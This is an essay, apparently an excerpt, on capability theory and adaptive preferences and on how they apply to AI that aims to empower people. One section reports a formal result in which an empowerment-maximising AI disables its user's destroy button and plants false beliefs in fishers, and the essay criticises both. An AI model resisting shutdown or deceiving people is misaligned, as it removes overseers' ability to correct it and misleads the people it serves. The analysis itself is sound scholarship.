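Economists usually accept the Pareto principle, under which one outcome is better than another if it gives some people more utility and nobody less. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell proved in 2001 that any method of assessing policies that is not based solely on people's welfare sometimes violates this principle. Pattanaik and Xu show that this theorem follows from one of their own results.

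To prove this, suppose a town can have either evening buses or better television reception, and every resident would be equally satisfied with either. An AI that compares capabilities ranks the buses higher, because people would be able to go to more places. Now suppose each resident has to pay a small fee, say £1, for the buses but nothing for the television. Every resident now prefers the television, but if the AI's ranking is continuous, a small enough fee will not change it, and the AI will still choose the buses.

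The same argument works for any metric that can rank one outcome above another even though each person is equally satisfied in both. These include capabilities, primary goods and mixtures of either with satisfaction, such as Sen's own view.

Pattanaik and Xu prove that we can't avoid the theorem by following people's preferences whenever they agree and looking at capabilities only when they conflict, because this rule also produces a cycle. The reasoning is the same as for Maya and Joel, with two people's satisfaction in place of health and schooling.

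A capability theorist can accept the conclusion but deny that it is so bad. Sen said in 1979 that taking account of liberty might already require giving up the Pareto principle. Agreement between people is good evidence about what is best for them when they know their options and have formed their own wishes freely, but weaker evidence when they have all adapted to the same restriction. For example, if nobody in the town has ever been able to go out in the evening, their indifference to buses is a poor reason not to run any.

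This reply is strong for adapted preferences, but the theorem covers all other preferences too. Suppose the residents have had evening buses for years, know exactly what they cost, and all prefer television. It is hard to say for whose sake the AI would run the buses. An AI that followed extrapolated wishes would avoid this difficulty, because it would give the residents what they would all want on reflection. An AI that followed capabilities would need some way of telling the two towns apart.

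How much this matters depends on how far the metric can depart from people's wishes. If an extra evening bus is worth only a few pence in the AI's ranking, the residents will never lose more than a few pence each. The loss could be much larger if the metric gives heavy weight to things nobody values.

### Heitzig and Potham's formulas

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) turn capabilities into a number that an AI could try to increase. A goal is any condition of the world that someone might want, such as Usha being at the clinic. The AI uses a model of the world, including how each person would behave if they had a given goal, to work out which goals people could attain. It does not try to find out what anyone wants.

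Their formula for attaining a goal starts from the probability that the person will reach it, and reduces this for delay:

C = 1 if the goal is already met; otherwise C = γ × (the expected value of C one step later)

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later success count for less. If γ is 0.9 and Usha is certain to reach the clinic in exactly two steps, C is 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.81. If a breakdown gives her an even chance of ever getting there, C is about 0.41. If she uses a wheelchair and there is no ramp or other way to get there, C is 0. Conversion factors enter the calculation without anyone having to list them, and so do social norms, since the model includes how people expect one another to behave.

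Individual power combines a person's scores for all the goals they might have:

I = log₂(C₁² + C₂² + … + Cₙ²)

Heitzig and Potham allow any exponent above 1, but give reasons for using 2. The logarithm measures power in bits, so each doubling of the total adds one bit. Someone who can attain any of four goals for certain has log₂ 4 = 2 bits of power.

Squaring the scores gives more weight to goals a person can attain reliably. A person who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with two different possible results, she can attain any one of four goals half the time. The squared scores add up to 4 × ¼, or 1, so she has 0 bits.

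Unlike Pattanaik and Xu's counting rule, this formula can rank a longer menu below a shorter one, because it accounts for the mistakes people make when they have too many options. Suppose the chance that someone picks the option she wants from a menu of k is 20 ÷ (20 + k − 1). A menu of 4 is then worth about as much as 3 options she could choose from without error, and a menu of 19 is worth about 5.3. A menu of 100 is worth only about 2.8, less than the menu of 4.

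Aggregate power combines the results for different people:

P = −log₂(2^(−ξI₁) + 2^(−ξI₂) + …)

The inequality parameter, ξ, sets how much priority goes to people with little power. When ξ is 1 and all goals are certain, the formula divides 1 by the number of goals each person can attain, adds the results, and takes the negative logarithm of the sum. If Vera can attain four goals for certain and Sam only one, the sum is 1/4 + 1 = 1.25, and the formula gives −log(1.25).

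| | Vera's goals | Sam's goals | Sum | Aggregate power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 4 | 1 | ¼ + 1 = 1.25 | −0.32 bits |
| Sam's goals double | 4 | 2 | ¼ + ½ = 0.75 | 0.42 bits |
| Vera's goals double | 8 | 1 | ⅛ + 1 = 1.125 | −0.17 bits |

Doubling Sam's goals adds about 0.74 bits, while doubling Vera's adds only 0.15, although Vera gains four goals and Sam gains one. As long as Sam has only one goal, the sum can't fall below 1, so aggregate power can't rise above 0 however many goals Vera gains. One extra goal for Sam therefore raises aggregate power more than any number of extra goals for Vera.

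This is less extreme than leximin, which Sen criticised for ignoring how many people gain. Suppose three people can each achieve two goals with certainty, and one of them loses a goal. If ξ is 1, no gain for only one of the others can make up for the loss, but gains for both can if each ends up with more than four goals. If ξ is 3, even gains for seven others would not be enough, however large. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and suggest that a belief in minimal individual rights could justify it.

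Two further formulas extend the calculation over time and uncertain futures. The AI then tends to choose actions that raise long-term power, but not always the highest-scoring one, because the metric may miss something important.

### Muted wishes and coloured lamps

The woman in the town without evening buses has at most a faint wish for the class, so CEV, which weighs wishes by their strength, might give it little importance. Heitzig and Potham's formula does not depend on whether she wishes for it. Suppose she can do four things for certain on an evening at home, and a bus would add four more across the valley. Her power would rise from 2 bits to 3, as it would for a neighbour who longed to go. The AI would not have to know whether or how she had adapted, or what she would want after reflection.

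This is the best feature of the approach, but it comes from a condition that Heitzig and Potham call neutrality, which says that a person's power may depend on how attainable her possible goals are, but not on which goals they are. When every goal can be attained with certainty, their formula gives the same ranking as counting options, so Sen's objection to Pattanaik and Xu applies here too.

Suppose Usha can attain two goals for certain. A tap would add one more, drinking clean water at home. A lamp that shines in six colours would add six, if the AI lists each colour as a separate goal. The tap would raise her power to log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and the lamp to log₂ 8, or 3 bits. If everyone in the village were in Usha's position, they would all want taps, and the AI would buy lamps. This conflict with their unanimous wishes is much larger than a £1 fee.

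If the AI listed "having light" as a single goal, the tap and the lamp would tie. But whoever writes the list has to decide what counts as one goal, which raises the index problem again. Heitzig and Potham say independent testers should examine, among other things, the choice of possible goals and how finely the model divides up the world.

They could also reply that clean water protects Usha's health as well as satisfying her thirst. If she falls ill, she will be able to do less next year, and their long-term formula counts that loss. If enough future goals depend on her health, the tap would score higher. This is a good reply for health, food and mobility, which people need for almost anything else. It is less convincing for things that matter in themselves. Relief from pain in the last week of life makes few new goals achievable, so it might score lower than a remote control with many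 buttons.

Heitzig and Potham mention a compromise in which the AI gradually learns what people want and gives more weight to their likely goals. Coloured lamps would then lose most of their importance. But if the AI learned from what the woman in the town asks for and does, it would probably conclude that she is unlikely to want an evening class, and her muted wishes would again count for little. Giving more weight to people's actual goals makes the AI depend more on wishes that may have adapted to their circumstances.

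### False beliefs and the destroy button

The formulas could also lead an AI to behave in ways few people would call empowering. Heitzig and Potham expect that it might give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them attain their goals. Suppose a lake will run out of fish unless everyone limits their catch, and each fisher will do so only if they think the others will. The AI could falsely tell each fisher that the others had agreed. If they all believed it, the fish would survive and everyone could do more in later years. Heitzig and Potham suggest adding a penalty for gaps between what people believe about others and what the AI's own model predicts about them.

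They also prove a result about an AI that controls whether its user can pause or destroy it. The user can do more with the AI's help than without it. A pause removes that help for a while but gives the user an extra choice, so the AI usually leaves the pause button on. Destruction removes the help permanently, so in most cases the AI disables the destroy button. In one simulation, a user had 100 bits of power with the AI's help and 90 without it. The AI disabled the destroy button unless the user was very unlikely to press it, and left the pause button on as long as the chance of a pause at each step was below about one in eleven.

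Heitzig and Potham say it is unclear whether such behaviour is undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases human power as they measure it. But their measure treats trivial and vital goals alike. If the AI has bought a village coloured lamps instead of taps, the villagers have a good reason to want to switch it off permanently, and they need to be able to because its index is flawed. The AI, however, will calculate that they would lose power by switching it off.

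### Thresholds instead of a total

London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, also put Sen's ideas into mathematical form, but they do not reduce a person's life to one number. In their notation, a person has a set of resources, x, and personal characteristics, c, and lives in social conditions, s. She can put the resources to use in various ways, f, and each way gives her a bundle of functionings:

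b = f(x; s, c)

Her freedom is the set of all bundles she could reach by choosing different resources and ways of using them. London and Heidari give the example of strong legs, which let someone use a two-storey house as safe shelter. When an older person's legs weaken, x stays the same but c changes, so the same house is less safe for her.

They object to representing a person's well-being by a single utility function, because that assumes that every part of a life fits on one scale and that any part may acceptably be traded for another. Instead, like Nussbaum, they set a threshold in each of several areas of life, and someone has to specify the areas. Above the thresholds, people may prioritize whatever matters most in their own plans.

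On this view, a lamp cannot make up for a lack of clean water, however many colours it has. London and Heidari also distinguish trivial benefits from meaningful ones, which help a person carry out the projects she cares about. Their approach can avoid the cycle with Maya and Joel. Once both are above the thresholds, Maya can put health first in her own life and Joel can put schooling first in his, and nobody has to decide which of them is better off.

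Heitzig and Potham reply that a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile, and that an AI would need to understand the items deeply to apply it. Their own AI mainly has to predict which actions lead to which states of the world, which is an advantage for anyone who wants a formula that a machine can compute. But the example of the coloured lamps suggests that an AI cannot avoid questions of meaning for long, since someone must decide which differences between states of the world are worth counting.

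London and Heidari offer their model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers. They do not currently intend a machine to apply its criteria automatically, and they expect that automating it would raise serious ethical and technical difficulties. The model gives designers good reasons to reject some systems, such as one that offers Usha a lamp when she has no water. It helps less when two people are both below a threshold. If Usha lacks clean water, Vani cannot reach a doctor, and the council can afford to help only one of them, both have a claim, and someone still has to decide how much weight to give clean water relative to seeing a doctor.

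## Who decides which preferences are adaptive?

If Usha says clean water hardly matters to her, an AI could spend the council's money on getting Vani to a doctor, or it could conclude that Usha has adapted to bad water and buy the tap anyway. If that conclusion is wrong, the AI has dismissed what she knows about her own life, and it will probably make the same mistake about everyone who resembles her.

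In debating which preferences are adaptive, philosophers have mainly discussed disabled people who rate their lives highly and women who defend customs that outsiders consider oppressive.

### Disabled people who like their lives

Rebecca Atkinson, a writer who had slowly gone blind from a disease, was inclined to refuse a cure if one became possible. Her other senses had sharpened, and she thought a blind life was different from a sighted one but no worse. Many sighted people would suspect that her preference had adapted to her blindness, like that of the fox who decided the grapes he couldn't reach were sour.

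In *Disability, Minority, and Difference*, the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes (2009) replies that this suspicion assumes what is in dispute. People usually understand an adaptive preference as one that accommodates something bad. To call Atkinson's preference adaptive, we must already believe that blindness made her life worse, and her testimony is evidence against that belief. If we use the belief to discard her testimony, nothing a blind person says can count against the belief.

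Barnes accepts that disability makes parts of life harder. She compares it to being gay, which can also bring hardships, some of which don't come from prejudice. Two men, for example, cannot have a biological child together. Many gay people still say that being gay has made their lives better overall, and few of us would explain that as adaptation. Barnes allows that disabled people can be wrong about their own lives. She claims only that their reports are better evidence than the armchair reflections of people who have never been disabled. In *Precis of The Minority Body*, a summary of her later book, she calls dismissing these reports a testimonial injustice, meaning that people are believed less because of prejudice against their group.

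She still wants to discount the contentment of an abused wife, because someone has wronged the wife, whereas blindness is not something one person does to another. This reason does not depend on the wife's own opinion. It also applies to a deaf man who has stopped wanting a job because nobody would hire him, since he has adapted to employers' prejudice and not to deafness. It works less well for villagers whose well contains natural arsenic. Perhaps nobody has wronged them, but they may still have grown used to being ill.

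Marsh (2019), in *What's Wrong with “You Say You're Happy, but ... ” Reasoning?*, separates claims that Barnes tends to defend together. If a woman deaf from birth says she is happy and would not wish her deafness away, we should believe her. But if she says she would have been no happier as a hearing person, she is comparing her life with one she has never lived. A hearing man who is certain that deafness would make him miserable has the same problem.

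Disabled people also disagree with one another. Marsh quotes Ellen Painter Dollar, who has a condition that makes her bones break easily and says she hates her disability but not her life. In a study he cites, 58 per cent of people with locked-in syndrome, which leaves them conscious but almost completely paralysed, did not want to be resuscitated if their hearts stopped. Many disabilities involve poor health, and Barnes (2020) herself accepts in *Replies to Commentaries* that it would be wrong to say poor health is just as good as vibrant health.

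Marsh nevertheless gives a strong reason to hesitate before dismissing what disabled people say about their own lives. If ordinary psychology leads them to overrate their lives, it probably leads everyone else to do so too, since most people are biased towards optimism and adapt quickly to misfortune. An AI that discounted a blind woman's report that she is happy, but accepted the same report from a sighted woman, would be applying its theory of adaptation to only one of them.

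### Women who defend restrictive customs

Nussbaum expected a similar objection to her own work. She writes that feminists who criticise what women say they want are often accused of brainwashing women who already had their own ideas of what was right.

In *Minds of Their Own* (2002), Uma Narayan thinks two imaginary figures distort Western discussions of women outside the West. The "prisoner of patriarchy" follows a custom only because others force her to, while the "dupe of patriarchy" fully accepts it because her culture has shaped all her attitudes. Narayan argues that most real women are neither.

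She discusses women of the Pirzada community in India who wear the burqa. They complained that it made them faint in hot weather and that they tripped into drains because they could not see properly. They knew that seclusion had limited their schooling, and called themselves "frogs in a well". But many would have felt uncomfortable without the burqa, and they valued their reputations and the approval of their elders. Some also found it useful, because a woman could tell her husband she was going to the bazaar and go to the cinema instead, and he would not recognise her if they passed in the street.

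In Narayan's view, such women choose a bundle. The veil brings family support and a good name, but also heat and less freedom to move about. A woman may want only some of these, but she can't choose them separately. Narayan calls this "bargaining with patriarchy". Kandiyoti's *Bargaining with Patriarchy* (1988) used the phrase to compare the strategies women use to cope in different societies.

An AI that learned from behaviour would see that the woman veils, and might infer that she approves of the custom or that she once disliked it and has adapted. Both inferences would be wrong if she dislikes the heat as much as ever but has decided that her good name is worth it. The AI would learn much more by asking her about each part of the bundle than by observing what she wears.

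These women may still be owed more than they have, even if Narayan's account is right. They must accept or reject the bundle as a whole, and an outsider can criticise that limit on their options without calling them dupes. Narayan supports wider access to education and jobs, and she opposes government bans on practices such as veiling. When judging whether the state may interfere, she would treat a choice as autonomous if a normal adult, with no serious cognitive or emotional impairment, made it without outright coercion, even if it was the only morally acceptable option open to her. She sets this standard low deliberately, to limit state coercion, and meeting it does not show that the woman's options were good enough.

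Other women defend such customs wholeheartedly. *Islamist Women's Agency and Relational Autonomy* argues that liberal individualism cannot explain the choices of women who embrace nonliberal religious values. Insisting that such a woman must really be striking a bargain would be another outsider's verdict on her choices.

In *Saving Amina* (2005), Alison Jaggar argues that Western philosophers who explain injustice to poor women mainly by their "illiberal" cultures have a seriously incomplete picture. Inequality between the sexes is closely correlated with poverty, so she would start by asking why so many countries are poor and how richer countries have contributed to that. The correlation does not show how much of the inequality poverty causes, but it is a good reason to check the cost of school before deciding that a girl who left at twelve, and says she does not mind, has absorbed her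 culture's low opinion of girls.

### A poor guide to what?

Begon (2015), in *What are Adaptive Preferences?*, argues that critics such as Barnes object to one use of the term, while capability theorists usually mean another. Begon calls a preference well-being adaptive if it is a poor guide to the person's own good, typically because she has deceived herself or reasoned badly. A preference is justice adaptive if it is a poor guide to what justice owes her or anyone else, and Begon holds that such preferences can be entirely rational. A preference may be adaptive in both ways, in one or in neither.

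| | Poor guide to what justice owes people | No problem for justice |
|---|---|---|
| **Poor guide to the person's own good** | A hostage who has become attached to her captor and does not want to leave | The fox, who would enjoy the grapes but has no right to them |
| **Good guide to the person's own good** | A hungry mother who would rather her children ate | A prisoner who wants to be free |

Begon returns to the 1944 Singur survey. By the figures she gives, only 2.5 per cent of widows called their health ill or indifferent, compared with 48.5 per cent of widowers. One of these widows might have given her food to her children because she cared more about their health than her own, or because she would need them to look after her later. Given how little food there was, she may have judged her own interests correctly. Her acceptance of hunger still would not justify a government in sending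 her less food or deciding that widows need less than widowers.

Sunita, who loads tiles for 300 rupees while the men sort them for 500, may be in the same position. If she would lose her job by complaining, accepting her pay may be the best thing she can do, but the factory may still owe her 500 rupees. One can deny that her acceptance shows the pay is fair without calling her foolish.

The distinction between a reliable guide to people's interests and a reliable guide to what they are owed helps only those who, like Begon, compare people by something besides welfare. For a welfarist, what people are owed depends directly on their interests, so a reliable guide to one is a reliable guide to the other.

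Begon identifies justice-adaptive preferences by asking whether people had the central capabilities when they formed the preference, even if they did not value them. For example, a woman may decide that economic independence is unimportant. If she could have earned her own living, her view counts when people discuss which capabilities everyone should have, but if she never had the chance, it does not count against including economic independence. Begon uses the test to decide whose opinions shape the list of central capabilities, not to make anyone live differently.

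Begon thinks most disabled people would pass the test. Deaf and blind people can have the capability to use their senses, because a dignified life does not require all five. They often lack things such as decent schooling or work because of how other people have arranged society. She treats chronic pain and severe paralysis differently, since no social change would fully restore what they take away. If someone in constant pain said that freedom from pain was unnecessary for a good life, Begon would not remove it from everyone else's list because of that opinion. She expects very few people to say this.

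Begon's test is fairer than judging people by whether they agree with the list, but one difficulty is how to treat people who lost a capability late. A woman paralysed at forty has experienced walking, but she formed her present view of it after she lost the ability. Begon sometimes asks what people could do when they formed a preference, which would exclude her, and sometimes what they have experienced, which would include her. It seems better to include her, because she is one of the few people who can compare life with and without the ability to walk.

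The test also needs a standard of what people should have had. Begon lets this vary with what people at the time could reasonably expect. A sixteenth-century villager with ordinary health for the period would pass, but a widow in equally poor health in 1944 would not. This is a sensible way to decide what a society can owe its members, but someone still has to judge which expectations were reasonable.

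The distinction also doesn't remove every insult. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, holds that only well-being adaptive preferences are irrational, but that all adaptive preferences are nonautonomous. Sunita might still be insulted to hear that her decision was sensible but not autonomous, and by Narayan's standard it was autonomous.

### Three sources of authority

Nussbaum would use her list of ten capabilities to decide what people should have had. She defends the list as a political agreement that people with different views of the good could all accept. For instance, a nun and an atheist might both want the law to protect bodily integrity, but for different reasons. She places her view between two extremes. One counts every existing preference equally, so that Jayamma's acceptance of her wages becomes a reason to keep them as they are. The other, which she calls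 platonism, ignores what people want. Nussbaum uses people's desires to help identify the items on the list and to give it limited support.

People's agreement gives Nussbaum's list only limited support because, in passages Begon quotes, Nussbaum gives the moral argument priority where it conflicts with what people desire. If a woman rejects an item, Nussbaum may classify her rejection as adaptive and leave it out, and the remaining people will naturally agree. Their agreement is therefore less independent of the moral argument than it sounds. A partial defence is that the list requires little of those who dissent, since it consists of opportunities, and a woman who could go out unveiled may still veil.

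Sen declined to draw up a list of this kind. He did not object to lists for a particular purpose, such as measuring poverty, but he did not think theorists should fix one for every society before the public had discussed it. According to Begon, Jaggar also wanted the justification to depend more on procedures than Nussbaum allowed. Public discussion can correct mistakes that a theorist would not notice. Deaf people, for example, can explain that a school that concentrates on lip-reading and speech may leave its pupils with little other education.

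But discussion favours people who turn up and expect others to listen. If a town holds its meeting in the evening, the women who have stopped going out in the evening will not be there to say whether they want buses.

Under CEV, an AI would defer to each person's own extrapolated judgement about which of their preferences are adaptive. This avoids the charge that outsiders are imposing their values, as long as the extrapolation does not also depend on outsiders' values. For a man deaf from birth, an AI could ask what he would want if he had grown up hearing, or if he had grown up deaf in a town where everybody signed. The hearing version would probably hate to lose his hearing, and the signing version might see no reason to gain it. Each version knows things that the actual man does not. The AI has to choose between them, and the man cannot check its choice by talking to either.

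In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues object to this whole way of assigning authority. In their view, CEV treats an imagined, idealised state as a truer account of people's values than the views they express, and their disagreements as errors to filter out. They think this could become coercive, because anyone whose outlook does not fit the chosen model of rationality loses standing. If an AI predicted that a veiled woman's idealised self would unveil, it could treat everything she now says about veiling as a mistake. They add that some disagreements persist even when people have more education, information and time to think.

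The point about disagreement is a limited problem for CEV, which acts only where extrapolated wishes agree and would do less if they did not. The point about authority is harder to answer, because where extrapolated wishes did agree, they would take precedence over what people actually say, even if some of those people would be appalled by the result.

Leibo and colleagues would instead let communities shape the AI systems they use, within wider limits, and have the systems keep learning from people's approval and disapproval. They would divide control among users, developers, regulators and others. That would protect the Pirzada women from an AI that put its interpretation of them above their own. It might do little for Sunita, whose community includes the foremen and her in-laws. If she never complains about her pay, the AI can't learn from her disapproval.

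### What an AI would have to establish

Before calling Sunita's acceptance of her pay adaptive, an AI would have to answer several questions. Only some of them are questions of fact.

| Question | Fact or value? |
|---|---|
| How did she come to accept 300 rupees? | Fact |
| Which ways of coming to accept something make the acceptance suspect? | Value |
| What other work could she have had? | Fact |
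| Which options would have been adequate? | Value |
| What would she want if she had some particular set of better options? | Fact, if there is a definite answer |
| Which better options should the AI imagine, and how far may they change her? | Value |
| Is the AI asking about her own good or about what the factory owes her? | Value |

More data would help the AI answer the factual questions. It could look at old wage records, or at what similar women wanted after they changed jobs, though women who change jobs may differ from those who stay. But no amount of this data would show whether a choice between loading tiles and having no wage was adequate.

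Leibo and colleagues would not accept such a sharp division, because they think standards of evidence vary between communities, as other norms do. Communities do disagree about whom to believe, but whether the factory has ever hired a woman to sort tiles does not depend on anyone's norms, and it is worth finding out before arguing about the rest.

The word "adaptive" can make a value judgment sound like a factual finding. If an AI told Sunita only that her preference was adaptive, she could not tell whether it had discovered something about her past or applied a standard she rejects. If it reported its findings about her past separately from its judgment, she could correct any factual errors and dispute the standard.

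### Two kinds of mistake

An AI can wrongly discount a wish that deserves respect, or wrongly accept one that deprivation has shaped. Barnes concentrates on wrongful discounting, which can entrench existing prejudice. Begon replies, in a review of Barnes's book titled *Elizabeth Barnes, The Minority Body* (2018), that refusing ever to diagnose adaptation is also harmful. Oppressed people who do not recognise their mistreatment may get no redress, and others may not regard it as mistreatment because nobody complains.

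Both mistakes can be hard to detect. If a blind woman protests that she really is happy, an AI that has already classified her as adapted can treat the protest as another sign of adaptation. If the AI wrongly accepts Sunita's contentment, she is unlikely to make the complaint that would correct it.

Marsh argues that when we are this uncertain, the risk of causing pain and showing disrespect is a reason to lean towards believing disabled people. But he also notes that too cheerful a view of disability could leave them with fewer resources. When adaptation is rare, wrongful discounting is more common than one might expect. Suppose 100 people in a group of 1,000 have adapted, and an AI detects 90 per cent of them but also misclassifies 10 per cent of the others. It will label 180 people as adapted, but 90 of them will not have adapted.

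How confident the AI should be depends on what it intends to do. Let p be the probability that a preference is adaptive, A the cost of wrongly accepting it, and D the cost of wrongly discounting it. Discounting has the lower expected cost when pA is greater than (1 − p)D, which means when

p > D ÷ (A + D)

An AI might address Sunita's pay by getting the factory to open the sorting jobs to women. If she turned out not to want one, little would be lost, so D might be 1. If she would have wanted one and the jobs stayed closed, she would lose years of better pay, so A might be 9. The AI should then act if there is more than a 10 per cent chance that her acceptance is adaptive. Moving her to a sorting job against her stated wish would seriously harm her if she had good reasons to stay where she was, so D might be 9. If the jobs were already open, she would lose less by staying for now, so A might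 be 1. The AI would then need to be more than 90 per cent sure that her acceptance is adaptive.

These figures are invented, and estimating real ones would again involve value judgements. But the same doubt about Sunita's contentment can justify opening a job to her while being far too weak to justify forcing her into it. Once the job is open, she can turn it down, and her refusal would be much better evidence of what she wants than her silence was.

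## Does correcting adaptive preferences justify overriding what people say they want?

Suppose the factory now lets women sort tiles for 500 rupees a day. Sunita has heard about the job and turned it down. An AI that still thinks she has adapted to loading tiles for 300 might reason like this:

1. Sunita's wish to go on loading tiles is adaptive.
2. An adaptive wish is weak evidence of what is good for the person who has it.
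3. So her wish is weak evidence that loading tiles is good for her.
4. So the AI may act against her wish and move her to the sorting job.

The AI may have misclassified her wish, and her refusal of a real job makes that more likely. Even if the AI classified it correctly, the third line follows from the lines before it, but the fourth needs further premises.

### Missing premises

One missing premise is about knowledge, because a stated preference can be weak evidence for staying in a job without being evidence for leaving it. Suppose that 50 of every 100 women who load tiles would be better off sorting them. Of those 50, 40 say they would rather go on loading, and so do 40 of the other 50. Hearing a woman say this doesn't change the chance that she would be better off sorting, which is still 50 per cent. To judge better than chance, the AI needs other evidence, and much of it will have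 to come from Sunita. She may know, for instance, that the foreman in the sorting room pesters women.

Another missing premise is about authority. A surgeon may know that an operation would help a patient and still have no right to perform it if she refuses. Parents have some authority over small children, but it doesn't come from accurately predicting the children's interests. An AI would likewise need some source of authority over Sunita besides accurate predictions.

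The argument also assumes that the gain outweighs what Sunita loses when somebody else decides for her. Whether it does depends on the good. Clean water protects people's health whoever chose to supply it, but a friendship or a religion forced on you is worth very little. A job falls in between. Sunita's back might hurt less in the sorting room even if she went there unwillingly, but she would have less control over her own life. Nussbaum's list includes being able to plan one's own life, so anyone who overrode Sunita to improve her capabilities would also damage one of them.

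### Milder and harsher responses

Someone who thinks Sunita's preferences are adaptive can respond in many ways short of moving her. The table lists the least intrusive response first.

| Response | In Sunita's case | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Discounting contentment | Nobody treats her contentment as proof that her pay is fair | Her contentment is weak evidence |
| Informing | Someone tells her what other factories pay | The information is true and relevant to her |
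| Adding options | The factory opens the sorting jobs to women | Some women may have reason to take them |
| Trying to change the wish | A campaign encourages her to want a sorting job | The new wish would be better than the old one |
| Acting against a refusal | The factory moves her although she has said no | Sorting is better for her, someone has authority to decide this, and the gain outweighs the loss of her choice |

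The order is only rough, because information can change a wish as much as a campaign can, and a new option may remove an old one. For example, once a town has evening buses, employers may start to demand evening shifts.

A law on equal pay is harder to classify, because it would stop Sunita from working for less than the men even if she wanted to. But the law can be defended as a protection for other women. If some women are allowed to accept 300 rupees, the factory can demand that all of them do. This argument doesn't depend on Sunita's own good or on claiming that she doesn't know what she wants. Legislators would still have to consider whether the factory would dismiss the women instead of paying them more.

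Sen's argument against welfarism requires only the mildest response to adaptive preferences. Even if his contented man who cannot move about has a claim to help, that does not mean anyone should make him go out. Nussbaum accepts more intervention, including programmes that tell women about their rights, open new kinds of work to them and encourage them to expect more. Sen, Nussbaum, Begon and Narayan all stop short of treating adaptation alone as reason enough to force an adult to live differently.

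### Capabilities without compulsion

Nussbaum limits what governments may do by making capabilities, not functionings, the goal of policy for adults. A government must make sure that people can eat well, vote and go to school, but it should normally leave them to decide whether to do these things. It should make sure that Sunita has a real chance of getting a sorting job, but she may then choose to keep loading tiles.

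Terlazzo discusses Nussbaum's example of a believer whose religion requires strenuous fasting. Religious freedom and adequate nourishment are both on Nussbaum's list, but the believer cannot fast and be well nourished at the same time. She therefore could not comply if a government required every functioning, but a government can secure both capabilities by making sure she has food and letting her fast.

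Children are the main exception. Nussbaum allows governments to require functionings of them, such as going to school, because adults' capabilities depend on what they did as children. If a girl of twelve says she does not mind leaving school, a government may keep her there so that she will have more choices at twenty. This is a good reason to override a child, but it could easily be extended to adults. Someone might say that Sunita's upbringing left her no more able than a child to judge her own interests, and that a government may therefore compel her for her own good too. To prevent this, the exception has to depend on whether she can understand the choice and reason about it, not on whether she gives the approved answer.

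Adults can also make choices that destroy their later capabilities. Suppose Sunita wants to sign a contract that binds her to the factory for life. A court could refuse to enforce it, leaving her free to stay as long as she liked or to leave if she changed her mind. It would do so to protect her future choices, whether or not her wish is adaptive.

The limit on policy is less secure if people need certain attitudes to count as having a capability. Nussbaum distinguishes an internal capability, such as having learned to read, from the combined capability of being able to read and having books. Terlazzo argues that some internal capabilities seem to require values as well as skills. A man who has learned to think only of himself may, in a meaningful sense, be unable to care about the people around him. If the same is true of other capabilities on the list, a woman who sees no value in equal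 treatment may lack the capability for it even when the law offers it. The government would then have to change her values before it could say that she was free to decline equal treatment.

Nussbaum does not draw this conclusion, and the argument works better for caring than for most other things. An atheist can go to church, and a woman who thinks schooling is pointless can enrol in school. They need only to understand the option and be able to take it seriously. If internal capability requires only that, governments can teach people about their options without requiring them to approve of any.

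### Two kinds of respect

A government can wrong people without forcing them to do anything. The philosopher Stephen Darwall distinguished the respect we owe people simply because they are people from the esteem we give them for doing something well. Terlazzo divides this respect into two kinds. Primary recognition respect means letting people live by their own convictions. Secondary recognition respect means treating them as authorities on their own good, whose ideas about how to live deserve to be taken seriously.

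Moving Sunita against her will would violate the first kind. If the government left her where she was but announced that her view of work showed she didn't understand what makes a life human, it would violate the second. Private citizens may say such things, because freedom of conscience includes thinking that other people are wrong. But a state that says them divides its citizens into those it trusts to judge their own good and those it does not. Terlazzo connects this with Rawls's concern for the social bases of self-respect, since it is hard to believe that your plan of life is worth carrying out when your government officially regards it as a mistake.

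Passing a law that some citizens dislike does not by itself have this effect. Terlazzo contrasts the rule that each American state has two senators with the claim in the Declaration of Independence that human equality is a self-evident truth. Citizens can follow the Senate rule as a way of living together without accepting any view about what is ultimately valuable. Similarly, a government could open the sorting jobs because women have a legal right to apply, without saying whether Sunita ought to want one.

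Nussbaum's position fails this test in at least one passage, where she writes that a habituated preference not to have an item on her list "will not count in the social choice function", although an equally habituated preference to have it does count. Terlazzo also argues that people who were once deprived may never recover their authority. Suppose Asha and Rekha both believe that women should not do paid work. Asha always had access to schools and jobs. Rekha had neither until she was thirty, but has since had both, thought about the matter for ten years and kept her opinion. On one reading of Nussbaum, Asha's view is not adaptive but Rekha's is until she changes her mind, so Rekha would lose authority over her own life because somebody else had deprived her.

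This is a strong objection to any account that ignores what people think after their circumstances improve, but a less convincing reason to ban public judgements about what is good. Terlazzo considers an adult woman who wants her genitals cut because she sincerely finds uncut ones ugly. A state that told her this conviction could never be compatible with flourishing would deny her the second kind of respect, even if the law allowed the operation. But the same state may have to speak clearly to protect girls who have not consented. Terlazzo accepts that other obligations can sometimes outweigh this kind of respect, and that a state may forbid something because it tends to cause harm without claiming that it has no moral value.

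An AI could fail to show the second kind of respect by giving some people's wishes no weight. If it decided that Sunita and a million women like her had adapted, and so ignored their wishes about work, they would lose their say in what it did without noticing any interference.

### Deliberating with the people concerned

Terlazzo suggests instead that adaptive preferences are the ones people would be very unlikely to have if they reflected carefully in better circumstances. Governments could still use a list like Nussbaum's, but only to find obstacles that may have kept people from working out what they want. Once people have the missing opportunities and have thought about them, governments would respect whatever they still prefer, even if it conflicts with the list.

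This is close to value extrapolation. But a government following Terlazzo would use its prediction as a reason to improve people's circumstances, then let them make up their own minds. An AI following CEV could act on the prediction without first improving their circumstances.

Khader proposes something similar for development workers. A worker who sees people living badly may suspect that they have adapted, but should talk with them before drawing that conclusion. The worker has to find out how they understand their situation, whether they would endorse a change, and which changes would make sense to them. The people concerned help decide whether there is a problem and what to do about it. Khader's definition of adaptive preferences still relies on a broad idea of human flourishing, so Terlazzo considers it too perfectionist. But the method protects people better than the definition does,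 because it gives them a chance to correct the worker.

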